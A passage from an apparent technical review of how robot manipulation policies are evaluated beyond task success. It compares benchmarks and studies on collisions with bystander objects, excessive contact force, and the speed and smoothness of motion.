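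The same experiment offers the best evidence that a policy could often have avoided the contact. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 20 starting states per task, with different random seeds each time for the simulated environment and for the noise from which the policy builds its movements. In the ramekin task, 19 of 20 starting states produced both safe and unsafe successes. In the cookie-box task, however, three starting states produced unsafe successes but no safe ones.

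The rate can change between tests. π0.5's SBU on LIBERO-Spatial was 23.5% in the main test but 14.5% in the rerun, which used different starting states and allowed 300 steps instead of 220. A difference of a few points between two policies therefore means little unless both started from the same states.

Evidence from real robots is thin. Fan and colleagues trained a small policy, SmolVLA, on a low-cost SO-101 arm and had it put four packaged groceries in a box, with ten rollouts for each. One of the researchers watched the videos and marked whether any other object visibly moved and whether the target slipped or fell too early. Four of the 26 successes had at least one of these problems. The robot lost its grip on the target in all four, though the target still landed in the box, and it also moved another object in one of them. Other objects moved in five of the 40 rollouts, and four of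 those five were failures. The study shows that unsafe successes happen on hardware, but it gives no useful estimate of how often a real robot disturbs its surroundings when it succeeds.

### Strict limits and unavoidable violations

The 5 mm limit is strict because Fan and colleagues chose it to separate touching an object from pushing it. They rescored the same rollouts with other limits to see how much the choice of limits affects the results. The table gives the average SBU in percent.

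| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.9 | 25.1 |
| Bystander movement 10 mm | 15.8 | 25.1 |
| Bystander movement 50 mm | 11.8 | 25.0 |
| Tilt 30° | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| Force 100 N | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Force 500 N | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| 50 mm, 30°, 500 N and twice the torque | 2.1 | 10.3 |

Doubling the movement limit from 5 to 10 mm removes only 2.1 points on LIBERO, representing the successes whose only fault was moving something by 5 to 10 mm. Raising the limit to 50 mm removes another 4.0 points. About two thirds of the successes whose only fault was a push of 5 to 50 mm therefore involved a push of more than 10 mm, so the bystander finding does not depend on movements too small to see.

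The force limit matters more. Halving the limit nearly doubles SBU on LIBERO, and raising it to 500 N cuts SBU almost by half. Many force violations are also very brief. When Fan and colleagues ignored peaks that lasted a single step, the fifteen best LIBERO policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of rollouts.

With every limit relaxed, only 2.1% of LIBERO rollouts were unsafe successes. These policies seem to often do things a careful person would avoid, but seldom anything drastic in LIBERO's fairly tidy scenes. The results look worse in the kitchens, where 19% of successes broke a rule even with the relaxed limits.

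Another doubt concerns the tasks themselves. For each task, Fan and colleagues found the policy that broke a rule in the smallest share of its successes. Even for that policy, the share was at least 20% in 15 of the 58 tasks and above 50% in four. In the worst task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. The other three were a knob-turning task in LIBERO-Goal (89.5%), moving an object from the counter to a cabinet (76.7%) and switching on a microwave (57.1%).

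If every policy breaks a rule on a task, the fault may lie with the policies, the task or the rule. The bystander rule is off for the knob task, no policy in the study ever exceeded the torque limit, and self-collisions were rare, so the policies almost certainly broke the force rule. The problem looks like the force rule itself or how the simulator handles turning a knob. If policies succeed at this task about as often as at the other LIBERO-Goal tasks, it alone contributes around two of the 17.9 points of SBU on LIBERO, without the policies touching any bystander.

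Fan and colleagues leave open whether to relax the rule for these tasks. If a person could do the drawer task without breaking a rule, that would show that the policies are at fault.

### A second monitor and human demonstrations

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) did compare policies with people, using different rules that can refer to the order and duration of events. For example, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch clean dishes afterwards. *SafeManip* also checked recorded rollouts from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365. *MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that such rules are hard to express in most safety tests built on LIBERO, because those tests examine one moment at a time.

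Their collision rule is closer to the definition of collateral contact than anything in SafeVLA-Bench. The rule allows the robot to touch the object it has to move and the drawer or appliance it has to operate, and allows a held object to touch the surface it came from and its destination. Any other contact by the robot or the held object that lasts longer than one second breaks the rule, however gentle the contact.

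The two benchmarks therefore count different contacts as violations. A robot that knocks a bottle across the table in a tenth of a second breaks the bystander rule in Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench but not Huang and colleagues' collision rule. An arm that leans lightly on a cabinet for two seconds breaks the collision rule, but SafeVLA-Bench does not count it.

Huang and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on every task. Across five policies on RoboCasa-365's 50 tasks, between 29% and 42% of rollouts broke at least one rule, compared with between 3% and 27% across seven policies on LIBERO. When a policy broke the collision rule in a kitchen, it usually did so about three to four and a half times in the same rollout.

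Fan and colleagues also tested versions of all five kitchen policies, which allows a rough comparison. On the atomic tasks, an average of 12% of the policies' rollouts were unsafe by Huang and colleagues' rules. By Fan and colleagues' rules, 47% to 59% were unsafe, depending on the policy. The exact versions and kitchens may have differed, but most of this gap probably comes from the rules, since Huang and colleagues set no limit on force. Any reported percentage of unsafe rollouts should therefore include the rules used to count them.

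Huang and colleagues counted rule violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is an event that makes a rule apply, such as grasping or releasing an object. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but every policy had some violations in its successful rollouts. More successful policies were also safer on LIBERO, but success and safety had no clear relation among the five policies on RoboCasa-365.

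Food-serving tasks were an exception, with about 0.10 violations per opportunity in successful rollouts, compared with 0.06 in all rollouts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robots reached the goal through unsafe contact. But policies seldom succeed at the longer kitchen tasks, so this result may rest on few rollouts.

Huang and colleagues then applied the same rules to the human demonstrations used to train the policies. On RoboCasa-365, people broke 0.73% of the rules that applied to them and the policies broke 6.6%. On LIBERO the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%. People can evidently do these tasks with very few violations, yet the policies trained to copy them broke the rules eight or nine times as often. Part of the gap arises because the demonstrations are all successes, while the policy rollouts include failures, which involve more violations.

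A person also checked the monitor on the demonstrations, reviewing all 81 violations it had reported there and 19 cases in which it had reported none. The person agreed with the monitor every time. This is good evidence against false alarms but much weaker evidence that the monitor catches every violation, because the review included only 19 cases with no reported violation.

### When a collision makes the task fail

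Few objects in LIBERO's original scenes stand directly in the arm's way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *VLSA* that objects there rarely collide with the arm, though Fan and colleagues' results suggest that "rarely" is too strong for LIBERO-Spatial. Hu and colleagues built a version called SafeLIBERO by adding household objects to 16 LIBERO tasks as obstacles, either close to the target or across the arm's path. This gave 32 scenarios with 50 rollouts each.

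π0.5 had learned from demonstrations without these obstacles, and it mostly ran into them. Only 17.1% of its rollouts were free of collisions, and its success rate was 57.8%, far below its usual score on LIBERO. Hu and colleagues watched obstacles fall over and hide the object the robot was looking for, especially when they stood close to it. The arm also got stuck. In scenes like these the success rate does respond to collisions.

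The success rate only partly reflects collisions, because a robot could hit an obstacle and continue the rollout. π0.5 succeeded in 57.8% of its rollouts, but only 17.1% of its rollouts were collision-free. It therefore hit something and still succeeded in at least 40.7% of its rollouts, which is at least 70% of its successes.

Hu and colleagues then added a layer of software, AEGIS, that corrects the policy's commands. A vision-language model names the most dangerous obstacle, depth cameras locate it, and a solver makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the gripper clear of it. The policy itself stayed the same. These are the results in percent:

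| Suite | Collision-free, π0.5 | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |

On three suites, avoiding obstacles came with more successes, as one would expect if collisions had caused many of the failures. On Long, the robot collided much less often but also succeeded less often. Hu and colleagues observed that the detours could take the arm to places rarely seen in training, such as high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically. Choosing between the two systems by success rate on Long would favor the one that hits something in more than four out of five rollouts.

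*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made safety part of the success check. Its new tasks include obstacles on the table, moving objects and simulated human hands. Each task specifies what the robot must not touch, and some also limit the force on a hand. The first violation ends the rollout as a failure, so the reported success rate counts only rollouts that complete the task without a violation.

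Cui and colleagues trained the policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations that a motion planner generated and people screened. π0.5 did best overall. On the tasks with obstacles on the table, it succeeded in 56.7% to 62.7% of rollouts, depending on the difficulty level, and collisions caused few of its failures. At the easiest level, it succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% failed without a collision. In such failures, they saw robots stop short, swing back and forth until time ran out, or carefully pick up the wrong object.

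Collisions were more common around a hand holding an object. At the hardest level of this setting, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of rollouts after training on 50 demonstrations per task and in 10.0% after 500. Its success rate rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%. A motion planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded without collisions in 87.0% of rollouts, so most of the scenes can be completed safely.

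The contrast with SafeLIBERO, where π0.5 collided in 83% of rollouts, is large. The scenes and rules differ, so the training data can't explain all of the gap. Still, a policy trained by imitation is unlikely to learn to steer around a bottle if no demonstrator ever had to.

Building safety into the success check also has drawbacks. Because the rollout ends at the first violation, nobody can tell whether the robot would have completed the task, so SBU can't be calculated. The success rate also can't be compared with ordinary LIBERO scores. A robot that stalls in front of an obstacle scores 0, just like one that runs into it, which is why Cui and colleagues also report the collision rate.

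## Excessive force

A robot can use far more force than a task requires even when it touches only the objects it should. It might ram a mug onto a shelf or force a plug into its socket at an angle. In LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a mug on the shelf counts as a success whether it was placed with 5 N or 300 N of force. For comparison, holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about 10 N.

Excessive force accounts for many of the unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues found with SafeVLA-Bench. On LIBERO-Goal, contact of 200 N or more made up over half of the violations in successful rollouts for 17 of the 18 policies, although some of these violations came from the suspicious knob-turning task. On RoboCasa-365, such contact occurred in 40% of all rollouts.

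### How a position command becomes a force

Most generalist policies output positions. They specify where the gripper should go next, and low-level control software moves it there. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Contact Harness*, explain how this can produce a large force. Their robots use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring joined the gripper to the commanded position. In free space the gripper simply follows. If a table blocks it, the commanded position can carry on into the table, and the spring stretches. Once the arm is at rest, the force on the gripper is

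$$f = K\,(p - p_r)$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring, $p$ is the gripper's actual position and $p_r$ is the commanded one. In their simulator $K$ is 400 newtons per metre, so a command that lies 1 cm below the tabletop presses with 4 N. On an arm ten times as stiff, the same command would press with 40 N, and an error of 5 cm would give 200 N. A policy that slightly misjudges the height of a plate therefore pushes the bowl down harder than necessary, and the bowl still ends up on the plate.

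The policy often receives no sign that it is applying too much force. *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls standard VLAs "force-blind". Cameras don't measure force, and the gripper or the object often hides the point of contact. The instructions in training data, such as "pick up the cup", rarely specify how firmly to hold the object. Accurate wrist force sensors are also expensive and fragile, so they are hard to use in large-scale data collection.

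The people who record demonstrations may not feel the force either. In *FAVLA* (Li, Tang et al., 2026), the operator steered the arm with a 3D mouse, which offers no resistance when the robot hits something. The readings of a wrist sensor were therefore turned into sound and played through headphones, with a different pitch for each of six directions of force and torque and a volume that rose with the load. Without an aid like this, a demonstrator could press too hard without noticing, and supervised fine-tuning would train the policy to copy the movement.

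Even a policy that receives force readings may react too late. Cameras typically deliver about 15 images a second and force sensors 100 to 1,000 readings, but many models reduce the force data to the camera's rate. They then execute a chunk of actions before taking in new readings, so the arm can keep pushing after a collision. Agents built on general reasoning models are slower still. Shan and colleagues point out that one decision takes seconds, while contact can change within tens of milliseconds.

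### The 200-newton limit

The 200 N limit in SafeVLA-Bench comes from rules on robot contact with people. ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with workers. It limits force and pressure for each region of the body, with separate limits for quasi-static and transient contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, such as a hand between the gripper and a table, and the pressure lasts. In transient contact, the robot bumps a part of the body that is free to recoil. For hands and fingers, the force limits are 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact. ISO included this material in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

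The scenes that Fan and colleagues scored contain no people. They used 200 N as a round-number proxy for the body limits and applied it to contact with cabinets, plates and bowls. They set the threshold for a severe violation at 400 N, based on the factor of two between transient and quasi-static contact. They state that these numbers are not certification thresholds. To certify a real workplace, someone would have to measure the force and pressure the machine exerts where it could hit or trap a person.

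A rollout that stays below 200 N may therefore be unsafe. A gripper that pinned someone's hand with 180 N would exceed the ISO limit but pass the SafeVLA-Bench rule. A force of 250 N against a sturdy cabinet would break the rule but may do no harm.

### Short peaks and averages

Most of the force violations are very brief. Fan and colleagues used the recordings to measure how long each one lasted. Each median below covers only the rollouts that broke the relevant rule.

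| | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with contact of 200 N or more | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Median longest stretch above 200 N | 1 step (0.05 s) | 4 steps (0.2 s) |
| Median share of steps above 200 N | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Median longest stretch with a bystander object displaced | 42 steps (2.1 s) | 47 steps (2.35 s) |

An object that the arm pushes aside usually stays where it ended up, whereas a force peak leaves no trace unless something breaks.

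Averaging contact force over a rollout almost completely hides brief peaks. Suppose a rollout lasts 220 steps, with a contact force of 5 N at every step except one, when the gripper strikes a shelf with 400 N. The average is 6.8 N. A robot that pressed with a steady 7 N would score slightly worse.

The recordings also show little build-up before a peak. The force is well within the limit at one step and above it at the next, so software that responds only when the force approaches the limit would often have no time to react.

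When Fan and colleagues ignored single-step peaks, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared, but only 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 did. The share of successes in RoboCasa-365's kitchens that broke a rule fell from 38–56% to 26–46%. Much of the excessive force in these kitchens therefore lasts too long to be a single bad reading.

### The accuracy of simulated forces

In a collision, the force depends on how quickly the moving object stops. If a one-kilogram object travelling at half a metre per second stops in 2 milliseconds, the average force is 250 N, but if it stops in 10 milliseconds, the average is 50 N. On a real table, the stopping time depends on the materials. In a simulator, it also depends on the length of the time step and on how soft the programmers made the contact, so the same knock could exceed a 200 N limit or stay under it.

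Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. MuJoCo, the physics engine they used, calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts, and the size of the remaining peak depends partly on the engine. Smoothing would make impacts look milder than they are, but recorded forces can also be too high. One starting state in LIBERO-Long has a contact force above 200 N in its first recorded frame. Twelve rollouts from that state broke the force rule at the outset, so the policies are very unlikely to have caused those violations.

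Measurements of steady pressing should be more reliable, because they depend less on how the physics engine resolves an instant of impact. In their own MuJoCo tests, Shan and colleagues report the highest force sustained for 0.2 seconds, specifically to exclude impact spikes. This measure would miss the typical LIBERO violation, which lasts a quarter as long.

Comparing policies in the same simulator avoids some of these errors, but the results still depend on the force limit. When Fan and colleagues raised the limit from 200 N to 500 N, none of their five test suites had the same single safest policy at both limits. Small differences in safety between policies therefore deserve little weight when they result from force violations.

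Their trial on a real SO-101 arm, in which 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, can't show how hard policies press. The arm has no force or torque sensors at the joints or wrist, and its motors' load readings are uncalibrated, so the researchers had to leave out every force rule. A wrist sensor would have measured loads on the gripper and whatever it held, but detecting an elbow leaning on a shelf requires torque readings from the joints.

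### Measured forces on real robots

Some research groups do measure force on real arms. Li and colleagues built FAVLA, a VLA that reacts to contact within a chunk of actions. Its vision-language model runs once per chunk and predicts how much the force is about to vary, as a number $\tilde{\nu}$ between 0 and 1. The action generator then runs

$$n = \max\left(1,\ \lceil \tilde{\nu} \cdot N_{\max} \rceil\right)$$

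times during that chunk, each time with the latest force readings. In free space, $\tilde{\nu}$ is near 0 and the generator runs once. When contact is likely, it runs up to $N_{\max}$ times and can correct the movement as the force changes. Another component adjusts how strongly the force readings influence the actions, so that they don't disturb the visual search for the target before contact.

FAVLA succeeded in 88.8% of trials on average across five tasks, 45.7 percentage points more than π0, a camera-driven VLA. The researchers measured peak force on two of the tasks, assembling gears and flipping a cardboard box, because hard pressing could easily break the parts. These are the peaks in newtons, averaged over trials:

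| Policy | Gear assembly | Box flipping |
|---|---|---|
| π0, no force readings | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| TA-VLA without force prediction | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| TA-VLA | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| ForceVLA | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| FAVLA | 7.6 | 10.9 |

Every figure is less than a tenth of SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N limit, so all five policies would have stayed within it on parts that the researchers considered fragile.

Force readings alone did not make the robot gentler. On gear assembly, both versions of TA-VLA received them and still pressed harder than π0. A policy that learns from demonstrations can use force readings to complete the task without learning to keep the force low. FAVLA's advantage on the gears seems to come partly from better aim, since Li and colleagues observed that it located the parts more accurately, so the loose gear hit the base less often.

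The same study shows that success and force can rise together. It added FAVLA's three components one at a time to a camera-only policy. Success rose at every stage on both tasks, but peak force fell in only four of the six cases. On gear assembly, force prediction alone raised success from 63.3% to 70.0% and peak force from 12.5 N to 13.6 N. On box flipping, the last component raised success from 80% to 95% and peak force from 10.1 N to 10.9 N. These changes are small, come from only 20 or 30 trials, and could be chance. Still, a team that measured only success would have kept both components without knowing that the robot might be pressing harder.

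Unfamiliar objects also increased the force. FAVLA's average peak force rose from 7.6 N to 13.6 N with a smaller gear that it had not trained on. When flipping a slippery new object, FAVLA succeeded more often than TA-VLA (50% against 40%) but pressed slightly harder (15.2 N against 14.6 N).

A robot without force feedback may press too lightly as well as too hard. *FORCA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent that writes robot programs, one with force readings and one with only cameras and the robot's own position. In one task, the robot wiped a marker line off a vase. With the vase fixed on a table, the highest forces were almost the same, 11.3 N with force readings and 11.8 N without. The camera-only agent had tuned its path to the vase over repeated attempts. When a person held the vase and moved it, that path no longer fitted. The camera-only agent's highest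 force rose to 17.5 N, yet the eraser was out of proper contact for 55.9% of the wiping time. With force readings, the figures were 12.3 N and 1.6%.

Peeling a cucumber held in someone's hand gave a similar result. The camera-only program pressed with more than 10 N for 13.4% of the peeling time, and the one with force readings did so for 2.7%. For this task, the share of time above a force limit is more informative than the peak force, because the blade digs in when the robot keeps pressing too hard.

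Shan and colleagues limit force in the control software. GPT-6 Astra chooses each movement, and Contact Harness divides it into steps of 20 or 50 milliseconds, depending on the robot. The software reads the force before each step. If the force in any direction exceeds a soft limit, normally 10 N, the software removes the part of the step that would push further in that direction, but the arm can still slide sideways or back off. At 50 N, the software cancels the movement. On a real arm, the agent fully inserted 136 of 150 connectors, with a typical peak force of about 20 N.

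In simulation, the researchers removed the spring-like control and the soft limit. Success at wiping the board fell from ten runs in ten to nine, and the robot still wrote a word in all ten. But its peak force, averaged over four contact tasks, rose from 9.7 N to 28.6 N. Success fell much more on insertion and pivoting a box, and those failures may explain part of the increase in force.

Hiding the force readings from the agent, while the control software still used them, only lowered the insertion score from eight successes in ten to seven, but it changed how the robot succeeded. With the readings, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the agent was easing the peg into line. Without them, all seven needed the forced final push that the task instructions provide as a last resort.

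### Writing force into the success rule

Some objects show excessive force by breaking. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) trained a robot hand to grip an egg and a tube of toothpaste with a specified force. For each object, they chose a low setting that should let it slip, a middle one that suits the task, and a high one that should break the egg or squeeze out toothpaste. The egg settings were 0.12, 0.4 and 1.0 N per finger, as read from the hand's actuators, so they aren't directly comparable with contact forces measured elsewhere. With the proposed method, the robot successfully grasped and lifted the egg in 70% of trials and the tube in 80%.

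When a robot picks up an egg, the success rate can give some information about force if success requires the egg to stay intact. If the egg only has to leave the table, a cracked one also counts as a success. Even the stricter criterion shows only that the force stayed below what that egg could bear, not how close the robot came to breaking it. It also doesn't help with a steel pot, which can withstand excessive force without breaking.

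*OopsieVerse* (Balaji and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other objects in simulation. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the benchmark converts contact forces, heat and liquid into damage, and tracks each object's health on a scale from 0 to 100. A rollout counts as a safe completion only if every object stays above 95. Each object has its own damage parameters, so the same blow can ruin a glass and leave a pan unharmed, but someone has to set those parameters by hand. The simulator also needs extra software, and errors in the simulated force would carry over into the computed damage.

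A simpler option is to add a force limit to the ordinary success check. If $S$ is the usual score of 1 or 0 and $f_u$ is the contact force at step $u$, the stricter score is

$$S_F = S \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\max_t\ \min_{t \le u < t+d} f_u \le F_{\max}\right]$$

The minimum is the force that the robot sustained throughout a window of $d$ steps, and the maximum is the largest of these minimums across the rollout. The score is 1 only if the task succeeded and this maximum was within the limit $F_{\max}$. When $d = 1$, the maximum is the highest single reading.

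Researchers set very different force limits. SafeVLA-Bench sets its limit at 200 N for a single step. In ablation tests of Contact Harness, Shan and colleagues failed any run with more than 50 N for 0.2 seconds. Tan and colleagues stop a rollout as a failure as soon as the force reaches 30 N. A 300 N knock lasting 0.05 seconds breaks every rule except the 50 N one, while a steady 80 N push lasting a second breaks every rule except the 200 N one.

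The choice of window should therefore depend on what could go wrong in the task. The rule needs a short window if the danger is a sharp blow to something brittle. For crushing or scraping, a longer window is better, and it is also less sensitive to errors in simulated impacts. The force limit has to be low enough for the weakest thing the robot might press on, including a person's hand if one could be there, but high enough for the robot to do the task. In the simulated insertion task of Shan and colleagues, the peg moves past a depth of 3 mm only under a steady push of more than 15 N, so a limit of 10 N would make success impossible.

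No single force limit suits every reader, so evaluators should also publish the peak force and its duration for each rollout. Anyone who prefers a different limit can then rescore the results without running the robot again.

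## Speed and smoothness of motion

A robot can keep its forces low and touch nothing outside the task, yet move jerkily or take twice as long as necessary. It still passes the success check if it finishes within the step budget. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their policy with the default policy at stacking cups on a real arm. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, but theirs took 3.50 seconds and the default took 6.02.

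Much of a policy's slowness comes from its training data. People who steer a robot remotely move more slowly than people who hold a gripper, and beginners often hesitate or pause. A policy that copies their recordings also copies their pace. Moon and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict how fast the quicker demonstrators would move along each stretch of a path. They used its predictions to retime the recorded demonstrations, which kept the path and removed the pauses.

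The pace for the cups came from the shortest quarter of the demonstrations. A policy trained on that quarter alone did poorly, succeeding in 9 of 30 trials.

### Measuring time, distance and roughness

Completion time is the number of seconds or control steps from the start of a rollout until the success check passes. A failed rollout has no completion time, so evaluators either leave it out or count the time until it stopped. The two choices can give very different averages.

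Path length is the distance the gripper travels. If $x_t$ is its position at step $t$ and the recording has $T$ positions, the path length is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert$$

An arm that wanders, or goes back for an object it missed, has a longer path than one that goes straight there.

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which a passenger feels as a lurch when a driver brakes suddenly. Evaluators can estimate it from four successive positions, recorded $\Delta t$ seconds apart, and average the result over the rollout:

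$$J = \frac{1}{(T-3)\,(\Delta t)^3} \sum_{t=1}^{T-3} \big\lVert (x_{t+3} - x_t) - 3\,(x_{t+2} - x_{t+1}) \big\rVert$$

Suppose two grippers move along a straight line from 0 to 4 cm, and the robot records their positions every 0.1 seconds.

| Movement | Positions (cm) | Path length | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 cm | 0 |
| Halting | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 6 cm | 50 m/s³ |

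For the halting gripper, the expression between the bars is $(3 - 0) - 3\,(1 - 2) = 6$ cm the first time and $(4 - 2) - 3\,(3 - 1) = -4$ cm the second. Their absolute values average 5 cm, or 0.05 metres, and dividing by $0.1^3$ gives 50 m/s³. Both grippers arrive at the same moment, so a success check would give them the same score.

Jerk depends heavily on speed because the formula cubes the time step. If the halting gripper made the same movement at half the speed, its jerk would fall by a factor of eight, to 6.25 m/s³, but it would still double back on itself. A slow policy can therefore have low jerk without moving more skilfully.

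Spectral arc length (SPARC) largely avoids this problem. It treats the gripper's speed over time as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Let $\hat{V}(\omega)$ be the strength of the oscillation at frequency $\omega$, divided by the strength at frequency zero. For a smooth movement, a graph of $\hat{V}$ falls away in a simple curve. Stops and starts add bumps, which make the curve longer. SPARC is the length of the curve with a minus sign, so values closer to zero mean smoother motion:

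$$\mathrm{SPARC} = -\int_0^{\omega_c} \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat{V}}{d\omega}\right)^2}\, d\omega$$

The cutoff $\omega_c$ excludes high frequencies that contribute almost nothing. Playing the same movement faster or slower stretches or squeezes the curve and its cutoff together, so SPARC barely changes.

All these measures need only a record of the arm's positions, so they are easier to use on a real robot than measures of force or collisions. Wagh and Rudrasamudram present an open-source library of more than 15 measures in *FRAME* and test two policies on a real SO-101 arm. They leave the library's collision measures for later experiments because those need contact or proximity sensors.

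### Two-armed robots in RoboEval

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot: lifting a tray, lifting a pot, packing a box, passing an object from one hand to the other, turning a valve, stacking two blocks, picking up a book and putting a book on a shelf. Each task has three or four versions, ranging from a fixed layout to one that varies the objects' positions and rotation. People using virtual-reality controls recorded about 3,000 demonstrations, which serve as training data and as a human reference.

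Wang and colleagues tested six policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy are specialists, trained separately for each task. GR00T N1.6, X-VLA and π0.5 are VLAs. π0.5 appears twice, once with all its weights fine-tuned and once with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

Besides success, they recorded 13 other measures:

- the share of the task's stages completed
- the number of control steps and the time in seconds
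- path length for the gripper's position, the gripper's rotation and the joints
- jerk for the gripper and for the joints
- collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the robot with itself, and slips of a held object
- the difference in height and in velocity between the two hands, which matters for keeping a tray level

On Pack Box, when the objects' positions and rotations varied, π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates but moved very differently. The figures for humans come only from successful demonstrations.

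| Average per rollout | π0.5 | ACT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 48% | – |
| Control steps | 567 | 614 | 130 |
| Gripper path length | 4.60 m | 1.68 m | 1.30 m |
| Gripper jerk | 27.6 m/s³ | 6.8 m/s³ | 28.2 m/s³ |
| Collisions with surroundings | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Slips | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Each policy's success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the six-point gap could easily be chance. The differences in motion are much larger. ACT's path was 2.7 times shorter than π0.5's and its jerk was a quarter as high. The results for lifting the tray were similar. π0.5 succeeded 32% of the time and ACT 26%, but ACT's path was 3.5 times shorter and its jerk was a fifth as high.

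The other measures also show differences between policies that almost never succeed. Three policies never succeeded at the tray-lifting task but completed between 35% and 48% of its stages. On stacking blocks, GR00T succeeded in 4% of rollouts and Diffusion Policy in 6%, but GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per rollout, compared with twice for Diffusion Policy.

### How much slower than people?

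Wang and colleagues report that even the fastest policy on each task was 3 to 10 times slower than people. The gap is probably smaller for successful rollouts, because the policies' averages include failed ones, many of which ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

The Pack Box figures allow a rough correction. If every failed rollout ran to the step limit, failures contributed 460 steps to π0.5's average of 567. The remaining 107 steps, spread over the 54% of rollouts that succeeded, come to about 200 steps per success. π0.5's successes would then have taken about one and a half times as many steps as people needed, compared with more than four times in the published averages. If some failures ended early, its successes took longer.

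The times in seconds look less reliable than the step counts. GR00T's rollouts of exactly 1,000 steps average 10.75 seconds on one task and 18.11 seconds on another, and the reported human time for packing the box is only 0.68 seconds. Measured in steps, the fastest policies took about 2 to 9 times as long as people, with failures still included. The human baseline is also weak for the two book tasks, where the figures show no variation and probably come from a single demonstration.

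### The most successful policy on other measures

Across the 13 other measures and eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate on a task also led in only 34 of 104 comparisons (33%). Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality.

With six policies, however, the most successful one would rank first by chance in about one in six comparisons, or 17 of the 104. It ranked first about twice as often. Success rate therefore provides some information about the other measures, but far from enough to replace them.

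The 104 comparisons also overlap heavily. The three path lengths have correlations of at least 0.95 with each other, and the two kinds of jerk have a correlation of 0.96. π0.5 had the highest success rate on seven tasks, and on all seven ACT had the shortest paths and the lowest jerk by all five measures. These results account for 35 of the 70 comparisons that the most successful policy lost.

On the eighth task, picking up a book, ACT had the highest success rate and also led on ten of the 13 other measures. The figure of 34 therefore depends a lot on how ACT moves, and could have been quite different without ACT in the test.

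### Low jerk without good control

ACT had lower gripper jerk than people on all eight tasks, and π0.5 did on six. Across all tasks, the policies were smoother than people in 26 of 48 comparisons. Yet ACT's success rate was never above 48%. When turning the valve, ACT had an average jerk of 1.0 m/s³, compared with 3.0 for π0.5 and 3.6 for people, but it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 72% for π0.5.

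Wang and colleagues attribute the low jerk to the way policies generate actions. A person steering a robot makes many small, abrupt corrections, and each one adds jerk. A policy produces a chunk of movements at once, and training on many demonstrations probably smooths out the individual corrections. Some of those corrections may line the gripper up with the object, so a policy that lacks them could glide past a handle without catching it.

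A robot that stands still has no jerk, so low jerk can reflect a lack of movement rather than good control. In the block-stacking task, ACT's rollouts lasted 877 steps on average, but its gripper travelled only 58 cm. People moved the gripper 42 cm in 84 steps. ACT must have spent much of its time barely moving, and it succeeded in 18% of rollouts. On Pack Box, ACT's gripper travelled about a third as far per step as π0.5's, which would reduce its jerk even if its control were no better. To find out whether ACT moves better when it succeeds, evaluators would have to average the successful rollouts separately.

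### Speed and smoothness in RoboLab

RoboLab, NVIDIA's benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, also records motion (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026). The study tested policies trained only on real-robot recordings from the DROID dataset. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that a robot can succeed even if its motion is jerky, meandering or slow. RoboLab therefore reports path length, smoothness (SPARC) and the gripper's average speed alongside the success rate. It also logs dropped objects, gripper collisions and grasps of the wrong object.

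These are some of the entries on NVIDIA's leaderboard in December 2026:

| System | Success rate (%) | Gripper speed (cm/s) | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0 | 8.08 | −5.05 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1 | 5.48 | −4.04 |
| Cosmic | 42.3 | 7.87 | −7.20 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | 39.9 | 5.32 | −4.95 |
| π0.5 | 28.0 | 5.35 | −8.34 |
| DreamZero | 25.7 | 3.64 | −6.41 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | 22.9 | 7.04 | −5.46 |
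| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2 | 4.30 | −6.87 |

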